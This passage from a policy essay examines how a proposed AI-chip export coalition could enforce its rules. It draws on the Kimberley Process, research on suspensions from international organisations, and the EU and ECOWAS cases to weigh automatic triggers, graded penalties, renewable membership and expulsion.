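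Several conditions made enforcement easier in Congo's case. The country needed to sell diamonds every year, so W stayed large after it joined. The evidence was a simple mismatch between two numbers. Congo was also a small producer with few protectors.

Where those conditions were missing, the Kimberley Process did much less. In 2009, after soldiers had killed miners in Zimbabwe's Marange diamond fields, its members restricted exports from those fields but did not suspend Zimbabwe. Russia, the largest producer by volume, has remained a participant since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The G7 countries banned Russian diamonds under their own laws from January 2024.

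### How often members suspend one another

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have collected the fullest record of suspensions from intergovernmental organisations. Their 2024 draft paper, *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, counts 104 suspensions from 1939 to 2022, or roughly one every ten months across all such organisations. More than half followed coups, rigged elections or other damage to democracy. Only 37% of organisations have a suspension clause, though some have suspended members without one.

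Withdrawals are more common than forced exits, but still rare. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) records close to 500 exits, voluntary and forced, among 198 states and 534 organisations since 1914, with no increase over time.

Suspension for damaging democracy hurts the suspended state. The 2024 draft found that political risk ratings worsened, investors lost confidence and other organisations were more likely to add their own sanctions. A coup scares investors even if the country isn't suspended, so the draft used a statistical model that separated the effects of suspension from its causes. But it found no effect on the level of democracy, the time until the next election or the chance of civil war.

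That result is discouraging, though it may not apply to chips. A junta that restores democracy gives up power and its members may go to prison, so K is enormous, while suspension mostly means losing a seat at meetings. An AI coalition would ask for less and could withhold something more valuable. The figures also leave out threats that worked, because a government that backs down when it expects suspension is never suspended.

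The treatment of important states is harder to explain away. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's earlier *Credible Commitments?* (2019) found that members shield geopolitically important states from suspension, particularly those with a lot of oil. The equivalents in an AI coalition would be the Netherlands with its chipmaking machines or the UAE with its capital. Their r would be low from the day they joined, and they would know it. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) points out that on average no single member is critical to an organisation's survival. But a chip coalition would be much weaker without ASML or TSMC, so its members have more reason than most to overlook a breach.

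### Rules for an AI coalition

A coalition should agree on penalties before any member commits a breach, because afterward every member will judge a proposed rule by its effect on that case.

**Automatic triggers** could pause deliveries when a member refuses an inspection or cannot account for a set number of chips. This raises r because nobody has to propose a penalty against a friend. The set number should allow for chips that are offline for innocent reasons. If one chip in 1,000 is offline this way at any time, a member with 100,000 chips will appear to be missing about 100 every day. A sensible trigger might be 500 chips that have not responded for 30 days, followed by an inspection and a decision within another month. Members could end the pause early only by a large majority, much as the EU's "reverse" voting would have worked for candidates.

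Excluding an accused member from the vote on its own case is fair, but it achieves little if the other members must be unanimous, because a single ally can block the decision, as Poland and Hungary showed in the EU. With 25 other members, a two-thirds rule would require 17 votes, so the accused would need nine allies to block the decision instead of one.

**Renewable membership.** Membership could expire every three years unless inspectors confirm that the state still meets the conditions. This would restore some of the leverage the founder had before the state joined. If any one member could refuse renewal, it could again make unrelated demands, so a majority should decide. A company financing a data centre over ten years would worry about losing its chips at the next renewal. The coalition could reassure it by making a lapse in membership affect only future deliveries.

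**Graded penalties.** Members will impose a small penalty more readily than a large one. A 90% chance of having 5,000 chips withheld is an expected loss of 4,500 chips, while a 10% chance of having 25,000 withheld is an expected loss of only 2,500. Neither would deter the member in the earlier example from abandoning all its duties, but an expected loss of 4,500 chips is more than enough to deter a late report or a missing customer record. Penalties could begin with extra inspections, then escalate to delayed access to the newest generation of chips, a stop on all deliveries and finally the loss of voting rights.

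A suspended state needs to know what would end the suspension, or it has no more reason to comply than before. Hungary's milestones and Congo's review visits both met this need. Deliveries should resume in stages, because a government can promise reforms quickly but take years to carry them out.

These rules would do little to restrain the United States, the coalition's founder. It controls most of what Pax Silica could withhold, so other members could punish an American breach only by withholding what they supply themselves, such as minerals or ASML's machines. The United States is also willing to leave organisations. United Nations University (2026) cites a presidential memorandum of January 2026 that withdrew it from a number of them. A government deciding whether to join would be right to ask for protection against an American withdrawal too, perhaps through supply contracts that remain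 valid if the United States leaves.

### The case against easy expulsion

Expulsion can eliminate the coalition's remaining leverage. The expelled member in the chip example would still have 100,000 chips, but it would no longer have to admit inspectors or report its customers. If it expected never to be readmitted, it would have no reason not to resell the chips.

A suspended or expelled state might also join a rival. The West African bloc ECOWAS suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after military coups between 2020 and 2023. The three juntas formed their own alliance, moved closer to Russia and left ECOWAS in January 2025. They might have left anyway, since restoring civilian rule would have meant giving up power. But suspension did not bring them back, and ECOWAS now has no say over them as members. Similarly, a state that Pax Silica expelled could turn to WAICO.

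Penalties can also harm people who did nothing wrong. When the EU acted against Hungary over the weakening of its courts, it cut 21 universities out of the Erasmus+ exchange programme, although their students were not responsible. If an AI coalition stopped all deliveries to a country, hospitals and universities would lose access as well as smugglers.

Easy expulsion can discourage good applicants. A government that fears the founder will expel it over an unrelated trade dispute will assign a lower probability, q in the earlier inequality, to receiving the benefits. It may stay out, or hoard chips and keep its ties with the rival in case it needs them.

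But a coalition that can never remove anyone has the same problem as Wassenaar, where a hostile member holds a veto. Expulsion should therefore be possible, but only by a large majority and after lesser penalties have failed. In most cases the coalition should do what the Financial Action Task Force did with Russia and suspend the member's benefits while keeping its duties in force. It should also stop sharing confidential reports with the member as soon as it has good evidence of a serious breach, because it cannot take back the reports or the chips.
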